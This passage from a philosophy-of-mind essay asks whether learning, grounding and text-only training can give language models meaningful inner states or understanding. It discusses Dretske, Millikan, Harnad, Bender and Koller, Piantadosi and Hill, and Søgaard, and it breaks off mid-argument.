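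Dennett is probably right about intelligence, if intelligence includes coping with the world. But understanding is different, because someone who needed a month to work through each sentence of a letter could still know what the letter meant, even though they would be hopeless in conversation. And if a computer understood Chinese at full speed, it would be strange if it stopped understanding at some point as its clock was slowed, since it would still do the same steps in the same order. The luminous room supports Maudlin as much as it supports Pinker, because the slow waves from the magnet are still electromagnetic waves, even though they are impossible to see.

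The calculation does weaken Searle's story in another way. In the original room, one man receives the question and returns the answer, so it seems natural to ask him whether he understood it. With a real language model, producing a single token would take ten men in succession, each working for fifty years without a break. None of them could memorise the model's 8 billion weights and carry the whole system in his head, as Searle proposed in his answer to the systems reply. Each man could truthfully say that he understood no Chinese, but this would tell us little about the whole process, just as a single neuron's lack of understanding tells us little about a brain.

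## Inner states that gain a function by learning from the world

Learning gives a program a history, though it adds no new kind of operation. If an inner state's meaning depends partly on that history, as several philosophers think, learning could still matter to understanding.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed one of the best-known versions of this view. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he agreed with Searle about the computers of the day. He wrote that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential to being a rational agent, whereas he lacked only many skills and much knowledge, none of it essential. His 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* sets out how a purely physical thing might come to have what those computers lacked.

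Dretske asked when a state's meaning affects what the state does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the word she is singing has a meaning, but nonsense at the same pitch would have shattered the glass too. Symbols in an ordinary computer are like the soprano's words, because their meaning matters to users but does not explain what the machine does next.

### The jay and the monarch

Monarch caterpillars eat milkweed, and its poison often stays in the adult butterfly. One of Dretske's examples is a jay that eats a poisonous monarch, vomits, and leaves monarchs alone from then on. He explains the change in four steps:

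1. **Indication.** Before the jay has ever tasted a monarch, some state of its visual system, C, occurs when a monarch is in front of it. C indicates a monarch in the way that smoke indicates fire. It does not yet affect what the jay eats.
2. **Recruitment.** The jay eats the monarch and is sick. Its brain changes so that C now makes it turn away, and this happens because C indicates monarchs.
3. **Function.** C now has the function of indicating monarchs, because indicating them is what gave it control over the jay's behaviour.
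4. **Error.** Something with a function can fail to perform it. If C occurs when the jay sees a viceroy, a different butterfly with similar wings, C misrepresents the viceroy as a monarch.

Smoke cannot be mistaken about fire. If a stage machine produces the smoke, then that smoke simply doesn't indicate a fire. Beliefs can be false, however, and David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, argues that every representation has truth conditions, meaning that it portrays the world as being some way that it may or may not be. Dretske's third step is what makes room for error. (Biologists have since found that viceroys taste bad too, but any harmless butterfly that looked like a monarch would serve his purpose.)

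The account also explains how meaning can affect behaviour. Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers an event from the earlier cause that gave the trigger that effect. Pressing a switch turns on a light, but the switch controls that light because an electrician wired it that way. Likewise, the electrical and chemical properties of C trigger the jay's turn today, but C causes a turn and not a peck because of what it indicated in the past.

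In a thermostat, similarly, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. But an engineer connected the strip to the switch for their own reasons, whereas nobody connected C to the jay's muscles. In Dretske's view, C therefore has original intentionality, which means it is about something without needing anyone to interpret it.

In *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (1996), Jason Richardson defends Dretske against Lynne Rudder Baker's charge that the theory is circular. To gain control of the jay's behaviour, C at first needs only its correlation with monarchs, which does not depend on what C does to the jay. The theory would be circular if C needed a meaning to gain that control and needed the control to have a meaning.

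The correlation itself is a bigger problem. Dretske required that, under the relevant background conditions, C occur only when the butterfly is there. But learning can work with a much weaker correlation. A jay benefits from avoiding orange butterflies even if one in five is harmless. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought the failure partly showed the way to a better theory. If Dretske made the obvious repair and required only that C raise the probability that a monarch is present, he would need another way to say what C is about. C also raises the probability that it is summer and that milkweed grows nearby.

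### Millikan on natural selection

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, had published a related theory in 1984. Philosophers call such theories teleological, or "teleosemantic", because they explain meaning by function. The encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that their supporters usually define a thing's function as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. If a pattern of brain activity helped a frog's ancestors catch flies by carrying information about flies, the same pattern in that frog represents flies, even if the frog has never learned anything.

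Millikan asks what must be true for a response to a state or signal to be useful. According to *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, she holds that a signal represents the conditions under which the receiver's response brings the benefits that explain why the signalling system exists. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if a predator is near, so the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Her account therefore avoids Dretske's problem with imperfect correlations.

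Dretske thought that a state's meaning explains an individual's behaviour only if that individual has learned, so he did not think natural selection could give an animal reasons of its own. Some moths, for example, dive when they hear a bat. Such a moth inherited the connection between hearing and diving, and nothing its hearing has indicated during its own life helped to produce that connection.

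For machines, the two views can give different results. An engineer might generate a thousand random networks, delete those that perform worst, copy the rest with small random changes, and repeat this many times. No single network learns anything, so none of them acts on the meaning of its states by Dretske's standard, but the selection could be enough by Millikan's. Most of today's networks, however, get their abilities from repeated corrections to a single set of weights, which is closer to how the jay learned.

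### Training a mechanical jay

Suppose a program controls a mechanical jay and has two sensor units. The "orange" unit is on when orange and black wings are in view, and the "flutter" unit is on when any butterfly is in view. The program predicts how good a meal will be by adding up the weights of the units that are on. Both weights start at 0. The result is −1 for a poisonous meal and 1 for a good one. After each meal, the learning rule adds half the error (the result minus the prediction) to the weight of every unit that was on.

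During training the jay eats everything it sees, alternating between monarchs and harmless white butterflies.

| Meal | Prediction | Result | Error | New "orange" weight | New "flutter" weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| White butterfly | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Monarch | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.875 | −0.125 |
| White butterfly | −0.125 | 1 | 1.125 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

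After four meals the program predicts −0.4375 for a monarch and 0.4375 for a white butterfly. If it eats only when the prediction is above 0, it will avoid monarchs. With more training the weights approach −2 and 1, which give exactly the right predictions.

All four of Dretske's steps seem to apply, so on this account training does recruit states in his sense. The orange unit indicated monarchs from the start, at least in a garden with no other orange butterflies. It gained control over what the jay eats because it was on during the bad meals. If it had been on during the good ones, its weight would have risen. It therefore has the function of indicating monarchs, and it misfires if somebody paints a white butterfly orange.

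The comparison is less exact for large networks. C already indicated monarchs before the jay's brain put it to use, but the middle units of an untrained network don't respond to anything in particular. Training changes both what they respond to and what they cause. The argument probably still holds, since both changes happened because responding to a certain feature reduced the error.

A more troubling difference is that poison is bad for a jay, but −1 is not bad for a program. An engineer could reverse the sign, and the program would learn to seek out monarchs just as easily. Dretske's four steps do not mention harm or benefit, so he could still accept that the program's inner states gain a function by learning. Someone who thinks a function must serve the good of the thing that has it would reject that conclusion.

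Dretske's account also distinguishes the liver from the jay. Liver cells make more of an enzyme after exposure to rifampicin, but the liver does not try out responses and keep those that work. The whole reaction evolved beforehand. A defender of the learning reply can therefore accept the jay's learning as the relevant kind without also accepting the liver's adaptation.

### The vector grounding problem

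In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière applied theories of this kind to language models. A language model first turns every word into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière asked whether these vectors could be about dogs or uranium, or only about patterns in text, if nobody were there to interpret them.

They first distinguished five things that people call grounding. A representation of a dog might be connected to actual dogs, to sights and sounds stored in the same system, or to other words such as "pet". Two speakers might ground a word by making sure they mean the same thing by it, and a program might ground a word by looking it up in a database. Only the connection to actual dogs, which they call referential grounding, connects a system to something other than representations, whether its own or somebody else's.

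The peer-reviewed version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a system's inner states to refer to things in the world. The states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the information condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text.

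The history is harder to supply, because a model learning to predict the next word succeeds if it gets the word right, whatever the world is like. So Coelho Mollo and Millière turned to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model gives several answers to a question, and people rank them by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that predicts human preferences, then adjust the language model to score well with it. If people prefer true answers, success now depends on what the world is like. States that help the model answer truly will survive this training because of the information they carry, much as C gained control because it indicated monarchs. A false answer then fails by the standard the model acquired in training, even if the model gives many false answers.

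This argument has a gap, because the people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Many people wrongly believe that Napoleon was unusually short. If they rank "Napoleon was short" above a correct answer, training will strengthen whatever states produced the mistake. Those states would then have the function of matching the raters' opinions, and Napoleon's height would matter only as far as the raters knew it. Training on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a piece of code runs, removes the dependence on opinion. But the functions that states gain this way relate only to what the check measures, which is rarely an everyday object such as a hamburger.

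In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that in-context learning could give a model a temporary function of this kind, for example when a prompt shows it how colour words match colour codes. They counted this as real learning because other researchers had found that it works somewhat like gradient descent, but without changing the weights. However, in-context learning fits Dretske's account poorly. The jay's brain changed because of what happened after it ate the butterfly, whereas a model that reads a few examples usually gets no result from its own answers before it finishes.

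In a blog post about the 2026 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière said more tentatively that word prediction alone might sometimes be enough, most plausibly in a narrow area with strict rules, such as board game moves. They also repeated that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if showing that a model's states refer to things is not evidence that the model understands. One answer is that reference may be necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a system whose states refer to nothing could hardly understand. But that answer does not explain how a program could go from having a representation to grasping what it represents.

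Wojciech Kryszak raised a related worry in a comment under the blog post. Engineers, he noted, also tune simple industrial controllers, such as those that hold an oven at a steady temperature, until their internal states guide behaviour successfully. He asked how a language model differs from these controllers if selection for success is what matters. Dretske could reply that an engineer who sets the controller by hand does what learning did for the jay. But if the controller adjusted itself by trial and error, Dretske would have to grant that its states have a little meaning. That is acceptable if content is common and understanding is rare, but it leaves most of understanding unexplained.

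Other critics doubt that language models have even this much. Florin Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the right kind to look for, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that because people can use one expression to mean different things on different occasions, only a speaker's intentions determine what it means each time. On this view, a language model lacks the intentions its sentences would need to be meaningful. This is mainly an objection to the claim that a model's sentences have a meaning of their own. A state of the model could still carry information about banks even if the model never intended anything by the word "bank".

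### Searle and others on where functions come from

Searle had a more general objection to theories of this kind. In his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, he argued that functions, like computation, are relative to an observer. It is a plain fact that the heart pumps blood, but calling pumping its function adds the judgment that survival matters. If people valued thumping noises above everything else, he wrote, they would say that the heart's function was to thump and that a noisier heart was a better one.

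Millikan can answer that she means something definite by "function" that does not depend on what anyone values. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. Searle anticipated this reply and argued that if "function" refers only to a history of causes, we can no longer use it to say that a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, because a history of causes does not set a standard that anything ought to meet.

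He is right that a history of causes does not make survival good. But a much weaker standard may be enough to explain meaning. A town map with a street in the wrong place is inaccurate, whether or not accuracy is desirable. The jay's history provides a similar difference between cases where C did what led to its recruitment and cases where it did not. It remains open whether that difference amounts to real correctness or only looks like it to us.

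Training strengthens the objection, because people choose what to reward. But people also choose what to reward when they teach a dog to find drugs, and few of us would conclude that the dog's sense of smell has only borrowed meaning. The trainer decides which smells to reward, but the dog's own brain then connects those smells to its behaviour.

A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), proposes accepting that people supply the functions. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. An inner state has the function of carrying a piece of information if carrying it helps the chatbot answer those questions, even if the engineers don't know that the state exists. The abstract uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals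 in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but the abstract argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

This proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its present task, since they care about what its states do now. Under the proposal, training matters only as a way of producing a machine that works. The proposal also grounds the states' functions in what people want, which is where Searle said the meaning in a computer comes from.

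### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him as he stands near a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes to work at Davidson's house. Davidson held that Swampman could not mean anything by the word "house", because Swampman had never learned it.

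Dretske and Millikan have to agree with Davidson, since nothing selected or trained any of Swampman's states. Many people find this hard to accept about somebody who talks normally and seems to remember his childhood. In 2001, Papineau replied that teleosemantics is a theory about what representation turns out to be, just as chemists found that water is H₂O. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, and this does not refute the chemists. His comparison helps if teleosemantics explains actual minds as well as H₂O explains water, which is still disputed.

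For computers this is almost a practical question. The two notebooks with the same numbers, one filled by training and the other by dice, are a computer version of Swampman. The 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses a similar pair of language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the model produced by chance would lack referential grounding at first, but that even brief further training would begin to provide it.

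Copies of a trained program are much more common than programs that arise by accident. A company trains one set of weights and then runs copies of the file on thousands of machines, none of which has learned anything itself. On Millikan's theory, the copied states probably have functions. People copy the file because the trained states work, and a function passes from an original to its copies, as it does from a parent's heart to a child's. Dretske required the individual to do the learning, so on a strict reading the copies fail his requirement, as do moths that inherited their reactions. He could count the trained model as the individual, wherever it runs, but he would then need a reason not to count a species of moth as an individual too.

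Suppose instead that an engineer calculates every weight, without any training, and arrives at the same file. This network's states have functions, but those functions come from the engineer, as a thermostat's come from its designer. So two identical machines would differ in whether their states mean something in their own right, and no test of either machine could detect the difference.

Historical theories allow two identical systems to differ in understanding because of their pasts, even if the difference never shows up in behaviour. In the same way, a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. But a banknote's value depends on an institution outside it, whereas most people think of their own understanding as something they have now, whatever happened earlier. If understanding is like that, Dretske has explained how brains and networks come to have useful inner states, but something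 about the states themselves must explain the understanding.

### The butterfly or the pattern on its wings

Whatever gives C its function, we still have to ask what C represents. While the jay was learning, C occurred alongside a monarch, orange and black wings, and a certain pattern of light on the retina. C could have the function of indicating any of these.

In 1986 Dretske gave the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull the bacteria downwards, away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria swim up and die. One could say their magnets gave false information about oxygen, or that the magnets gave true information about the nearby magnetic field and the bacteria were unlucky. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple creature settles which description is right.

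Dretske thought that a creature with several ways of detecting the same thing was different from bacteria that steer by internal magnets. Suppose a jay turns away when it sees a monarch's wings, recognises its way of flying, or smells it, and all three work through the same inner state. The causes of that state share no particular pattern of light, but they all come from the butterfly. If the jay can also learn new signs of a monarch, there isn't even a fixed list of patterns that the state could be about. On Millikan's simpler account, the bacteria's magnets represent water with little oxygen because the bacteria benefit only if the magnets lead them there.

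The mechanical jay has only one detector for monarchs, so it is in the same position as the bacteria. The same uncertainty arises in real networks. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The network then labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. To the people who chose the labels, this was a mistake about wolves. But training had made use of a state that indicated snow, so on Dretske's account that state was performing its function correctly.

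Language models seem to be at a disadvantage here, because they receive only text and every reward depends on the text they produce. A sceptic can say that all their states are about words and raters' approval. But there are countless ways to write that a restaurant has closed, in dozens of languages. If the same inner state responded to all of them and affected the model's answers appropriately, it would resemble the jay's state with many causes, and it would more plausibly be about the closed restaurant than about any string of words. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models contain such states.

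### Searle's answer to the robot reply

One way to connect a computer to the world is to put it inside a robot. In what Searle called the robot reply, the computer receives pictures from a camera and moves the robot's arms and legs, so the robot can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Defenders of this reply think such a robot would understand words such as "nail".

Searle first pointed out that this reply gives up strong AI, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to running a program. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. The camera gives him only more symbols, as with the ticker tape, and he doesn't know that some of the symbols he hands back operate the robot's motors.

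Dretske's theory gives a reason to agree with Searle that sensors are not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In Searle's robot, a certain shape makes the arm swing a hammer because a programmer wrote that rule, as an engineer connects a thermostat to a boiler. But suppose the robot had learned to use the hammer by missing nails and correcting itself. The shape would then control the arm because of what it had indicated about nails. The man inside the robot would notice only that some numbers in his rulebook had changed. On Dretske's account this is expected, because the function belongs to a state of the whole robot, just as a tiny clerk passing signals along in the jay's brain wouldn't know about monarchs.

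### Harnad on sensing and feeling

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up. Like McCarthy, he allowed that someone who already spoke another language might manage it, but he thought it impossible to learn a first language this way.

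Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. The system would first store copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, so that it could judge how alike they are. From these it would extract the features that all horses share and that distinguish them from cows, and it would attach the name "horse" to those features. If "stripes" were connected in the same way, the system could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and would then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

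In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features that distinguish one category from another and so connect names with the things they stand for. The rest of the system could still combine those names by rules, so he saw networks as a complement to symbolic programs rather than a replacement for them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad has only connected one set of inner states to another. They imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have every connection we could want between words, sights and movements. But it would learn from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. Its pictures of horses would need something else to be about horses, such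 as the right history of selection. Harnad's networks could have such a history if they learned from the results of sorting things correctly and incorrectly.

Harnad also thought that sensing gave him an answer to Searle. A man can carry out any program because a program is the same whoever runs it. But turning light into signals is a physical process, and calculating how a retina would respond does not detect any light. Harnad argued in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989) that this leaves Searle with two options if understanding requires sensing. If the man does the robot's sensing with his own eyes, he sees the hamburger and can no longer claim to know nothing about it. If he leaves the sensing to a camera, he is only part of the system, and we can't infer from his ignorance whether the whole system understands.

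The argument is sound, but it covers little of what present-day machines do. A camera chip turns light into numbers almost instantly, and everything after that is calculation. Given a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks, the man would receive 150,528 numbers, three for the colour of each pixel, and could do all the calculation himself. It would be odd if the chip, which understands nothing, made the difference between a system that understands and one that does not. Harnad can reply that sensory processing in a brain extends far beyond the first stage, and that a machine might need the same. If so, his argument protects a kind of robot that engineers do not usually build.

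In later work, Harnad argued that even perfect grounding might not be enough for understanding. He imagined a robot that could do and say everything a person can, and whose words were all properly connected to things. He thought that it feels like something to understand a word, and that the robot might feel nothing. We couldn't find out whether it did by testing its performance. Unlike Dretske's account of the jay, this view makes consciousness a requirement for understanding.

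Harnad has also rejected Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion about language models. He agrees that words can pass on what other people have experienced, but only to somebody who has already connected enough words directly to experience. Without those connections, he says, a system can only link words to other words, as a dictionary does.

### Sixty-one hours of a child's life

Engineers have built a small version of the network that Harnad described. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used video from a camera that a boy in Australia wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period and provided some 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults speaking to him.

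The network turned each frame into one vector and each utterance into another. Training pushed the two vectors closer together if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and further apart if they did not. The training data had no labels showing which word in "do you want the ball?" went with which object, or whether the ball was in view.

Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four frames, one of which matched the word. Over 22 words, it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When they shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer went with the right frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent, so the network had learned from the pairing. A network trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. On plain photographs of objects from outside the boy's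 life, the child-trained network scored only 34.7 per cent over 64 words.

One child's home might have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Brenden Lake (2025), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of video from three children, including the first boy. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects, though the results differed from child to child. Bria Long and colleagues have collected a larger set of recordings from more families, with sharper video, described in *The BabyView Dataset* (2024). Alvin Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how often such recordings show what an adult is talking about. Clear matches, such as someone saying "look at the ball" with a ball in view, were fairly rare compared with those in the captioned pictures usually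 used to train networks.

These results are evidence against the idea that a learner needs special inborn knowledge of words before it can connect any of them with things. They are much weaker evidence that the network understands "ball". Searle would say that the video frames were only more symbols. On Dretske's account, training gave the network's states the function of matching frames with utterances from the same moment. Balls affected the training only because they were often in the frame when somebody said the word.

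The boy, by contrast, could ask for the ball and get it, or ask for the wrong thing and be disappointed. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training is more like his. Google's Gemini Robotics models and the π models from the company Physical Intelligence learn from pictures, language, and records of the robot's position and movements. Some of the models' inner states persist through training because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect on the world. A state that helps a robot pick up a ball is more plausibly about the ball than one that only helps match a picture with a sentence.

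## A language model trained only on text

A language model in its simplest form is trained only on words, whereas the network that learned from the Australian boy's recordings also received pictures. Such a model is the purest test of the learning reply because it learns and has billions of weights, but never receives anything except symbols.

### Predicting the next word

Training corrects a language model's predictions of the next token much as the man corrected his two scores, except that the model scores every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) gives two examples: "the cat sat on the" should lead to "mat", and "what is the capital of France?" should lead to "Paris". The task is harder than it sounds because some predictions, like the one about France, depend on facts. To predict well across millions of documents, a model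 has to store a great deal of what they say in its weights.

A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, so most of the long sentences a model processes are new to it. Counting which words usually follow which would therefore not be enough to predict the next word. A neural network can make predictions for new sentences because it represents words that occur in similar contexts with similar vectors, so training on sentences about cats also improves its predictions about kittens.

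The model receives numbers rather than letters, because software first replaces each token with its number in a list. It therefore has even less information than the man in the room, who could at least see the shapes of the characters.

Developers train the leading systems of 2026 on images as well as text, reward them for good answers and completed tasks, and connect them to tools such as search engines. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that a system that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "file" and "delete". But this feedback mostly arrives as more text in the model's input, and it changes the weights only if developers later use it for training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether such experience changes how a model represents words.

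The text-only case still matters despite these additions, because much of what a chatbot can do seems to come from its training on text. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) compares models that had only predicted text with versions that were trained further. In its preliminary tests, the text-only models struggled when asked to write a truly meaningless sentence. Further training on a small set of about 15,000 instructions and answers appeared to be enough to bring out this ability, although none of these examples involved judging grammar. Schüle likewise thinks that training on human feedback controls a model's output without much changing how it represents language, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think such training can give the model's states a new function.

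In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument against that view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. They define understanding as working out *i* from *e*.

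An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses and helps the listener work out the speaker's intent. "It's cold in here" is always about temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut the window. Bender and Koller hold that conventional meaning also connects language to things outside it, since one must be able to check a sentence against the world.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

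The octopus handles small talk well, because such messages only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are, but it has noticed that messages about catapults resemble earlier ones about mangoes and nails, so it replies as B used to reply to those, with "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has nothing useful to send, so A would discover the deception if A survived long enough.

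The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. Text on its own contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.

Therefore a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

The third premise is the most doubtful, and Bender and Koller provide a good example for testing it. They imagine training a model on all publicly available Java programs without showing it what happens when a program runs. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program correctly. They concede that public code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that the model could learn some of Java's meaning from these. But they think a developer would have to equip the model to recognise the tests.

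That last requirement seems unnecessary. If a line of code specifies that add(3, 4) should equal 7, a model will predict the 7 more reliably if it has learned to add, so next-word training favours learning what the program does, with no special equipment. But this works because the meaning of a Java program, as Bender and Koller define it, is a matching of inputs with outputs, and a programmer can type both. A word such as "coconut" refers to a physical object, which can't be included in the text.

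Bender and Koller also used the story to predict that a system that had learned only form would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. One could object that the octopus heard only two islanders, whereas a chatbot's training text includes a large share of everything people have written about bears. But Bender and Koller said the amount of text makes no difference. They thought the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say.

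The prediction underestimated how far a network can generalise from the replies it was trained on. Most chatbots have learned from more than text, so they don't refute the prediction outright, but it looks much less plausible than it did in 2020. The conclusion about meaning could still be true if the prediction is false, because a system might give excellent advice about bears even though nothing in it connected the word "bear" with any animal.

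Bender and Koller also argue that children don't seem to learn a language just by hearing it. In studies they cite, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a recording. Children learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. These findings about children aren't strong evidence about what machines need, because a language model gets far more text than any child hears and learns from it in a different way.

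### The National Library of Thailand

An octopus is hard to identify with, and in 2023 Bender published a version of the thought experiment that puts the reader in its place. You are in the National Library of Thailand and cannot read Thai. You have unlimited time and enough food, but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every book that contains pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. Could you learn to understand written Thai?

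After some years you might learn which strings of letters are common, which tend to occur together, and how to continue a sentence in a way that looked right to a Thai reader. People who think they could go further usually suggest a trick, such as finding the Thai translation of a novel they know almost by heart. Bender answers that such tricks rely on what the reader already knows about books, people and the world. McCarthy's linguist with a Chinese novel also had this prior knowledge, which a language model lacks.

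Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, groups the octopus and the library with the Chinese room as attempts to show that computers deal only with relations among symbols. The cases share this, but they support different conclusions. Searle argues that no program is enough for understanding, however it was produced and whatever sensors supply its input. Bender and Koller make the narrower claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. They accept that it could learn some meaning from text with photographs, or from talking with people, to the extent that these show what speakers intend.

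| System | Searle | Bender and Koller |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on text | Its program does not give it understanding | Cannot learn meaning |
| Model trained on text paired with pictures | The same | Could learn some meaning |
| Machine that learns by talking with people about what is around them | The same | Could learn more |

The definition of understanding behind the octopus argument also requires less than Searle's does. A machine that reliably worked out what speakers wanted would meet it, but Searle would still ask whether the machine grasped anything or only produced the right results. So someone can accept the octopus argument and still hope that a better-trained machine will understand, but if Searle is right, understanding requires something other than training.

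### Meaning from relations among concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill attacked the definition of meaning itself in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They defend a version of conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning largely from how it relates to other concepts. Their case comes to this:

1. What a concept means lies largely in its relations to other concepts.
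2. The way people use words reveals many of these relations, so they leave traces in text.
3. A model that learns to predict text acquires inner states that are related in similar ways.

Therefore such a model captures an important part of what words mean, even if its states refer to nothing.

The theory is most convincing for concepts that nobody can point to. Van Duijn and colleagues give justice, prime numbers and quarks as examples. Someone who knows that a prime has no divisors except itself and 1, and that 7 is prime and 9 isn't, has most of the concept. Even words for things we can see depend partly on relations to other concepts. People born blind learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue, and they use colour words sensibly.

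But a person who learns about orange from conversation has learned many other words by touching and hearing things. Abstract concepts may also depend on concrete ones, as prime numbers depend on counting and Harnad's "zebra" depends on horses and stripes. A text-only model has never touched or heard anything, so people's ability to learn some words from other words doesn't show that a system could learn all of them that way.

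Relations among concepts may also fail to determine what a concept is about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He associated both words with much the same things, such as being a large tree that loses its leaves, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. A defender of conceptual roles can answer that a tree expert's concepts do differ, or can accept that role is only part of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill qualify their claim with "largely", which leaves room for the second answer. If role is only part of meaning, a text-only model might have that part and lack the other.

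Experiments also cast doubt on how closely the roles of concepts in models match their roles in people. Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not infer that B is A. They could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. Mancoridis and colleagues found in 2025 that models could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to use one. A person for whom "parent" or "rhyme" had its usual role would rarely make such mistakes. However, van Duijn and colleagues note that models easily reverse a statement when it appears in the conversation, so the reversal failure seems to lie in how training stores facts.

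### Matching the structure of text to the structure of the world

If relations are all that text provides, perhaps there are enough of them to work out what the words refer to. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argued for this in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023):

1. The relations among word vectors learned from text resemble the relations among the things the words stand for, or among people's perceptions of those things.
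2. If two structures are similar enough and irregular enough, one can match them item by item without being told any of the pairs.
3. Therefore text can narrow down what each word refers to, perhaps to a single thing.

A map illustrates the second premise. Suppose you learn from a pile of letters that straight roads connect three towns, and that X is 20 kilometres from Y, Y is 30 from Z, and X is 40 from Z. You also have a map with three unnamed dots, which are 2, 3 and 4 centimetres apart. There are six ways to assign the names to the dots, but only one fits the distances, so you can label the map even though nobody ever pointed at a town for you.

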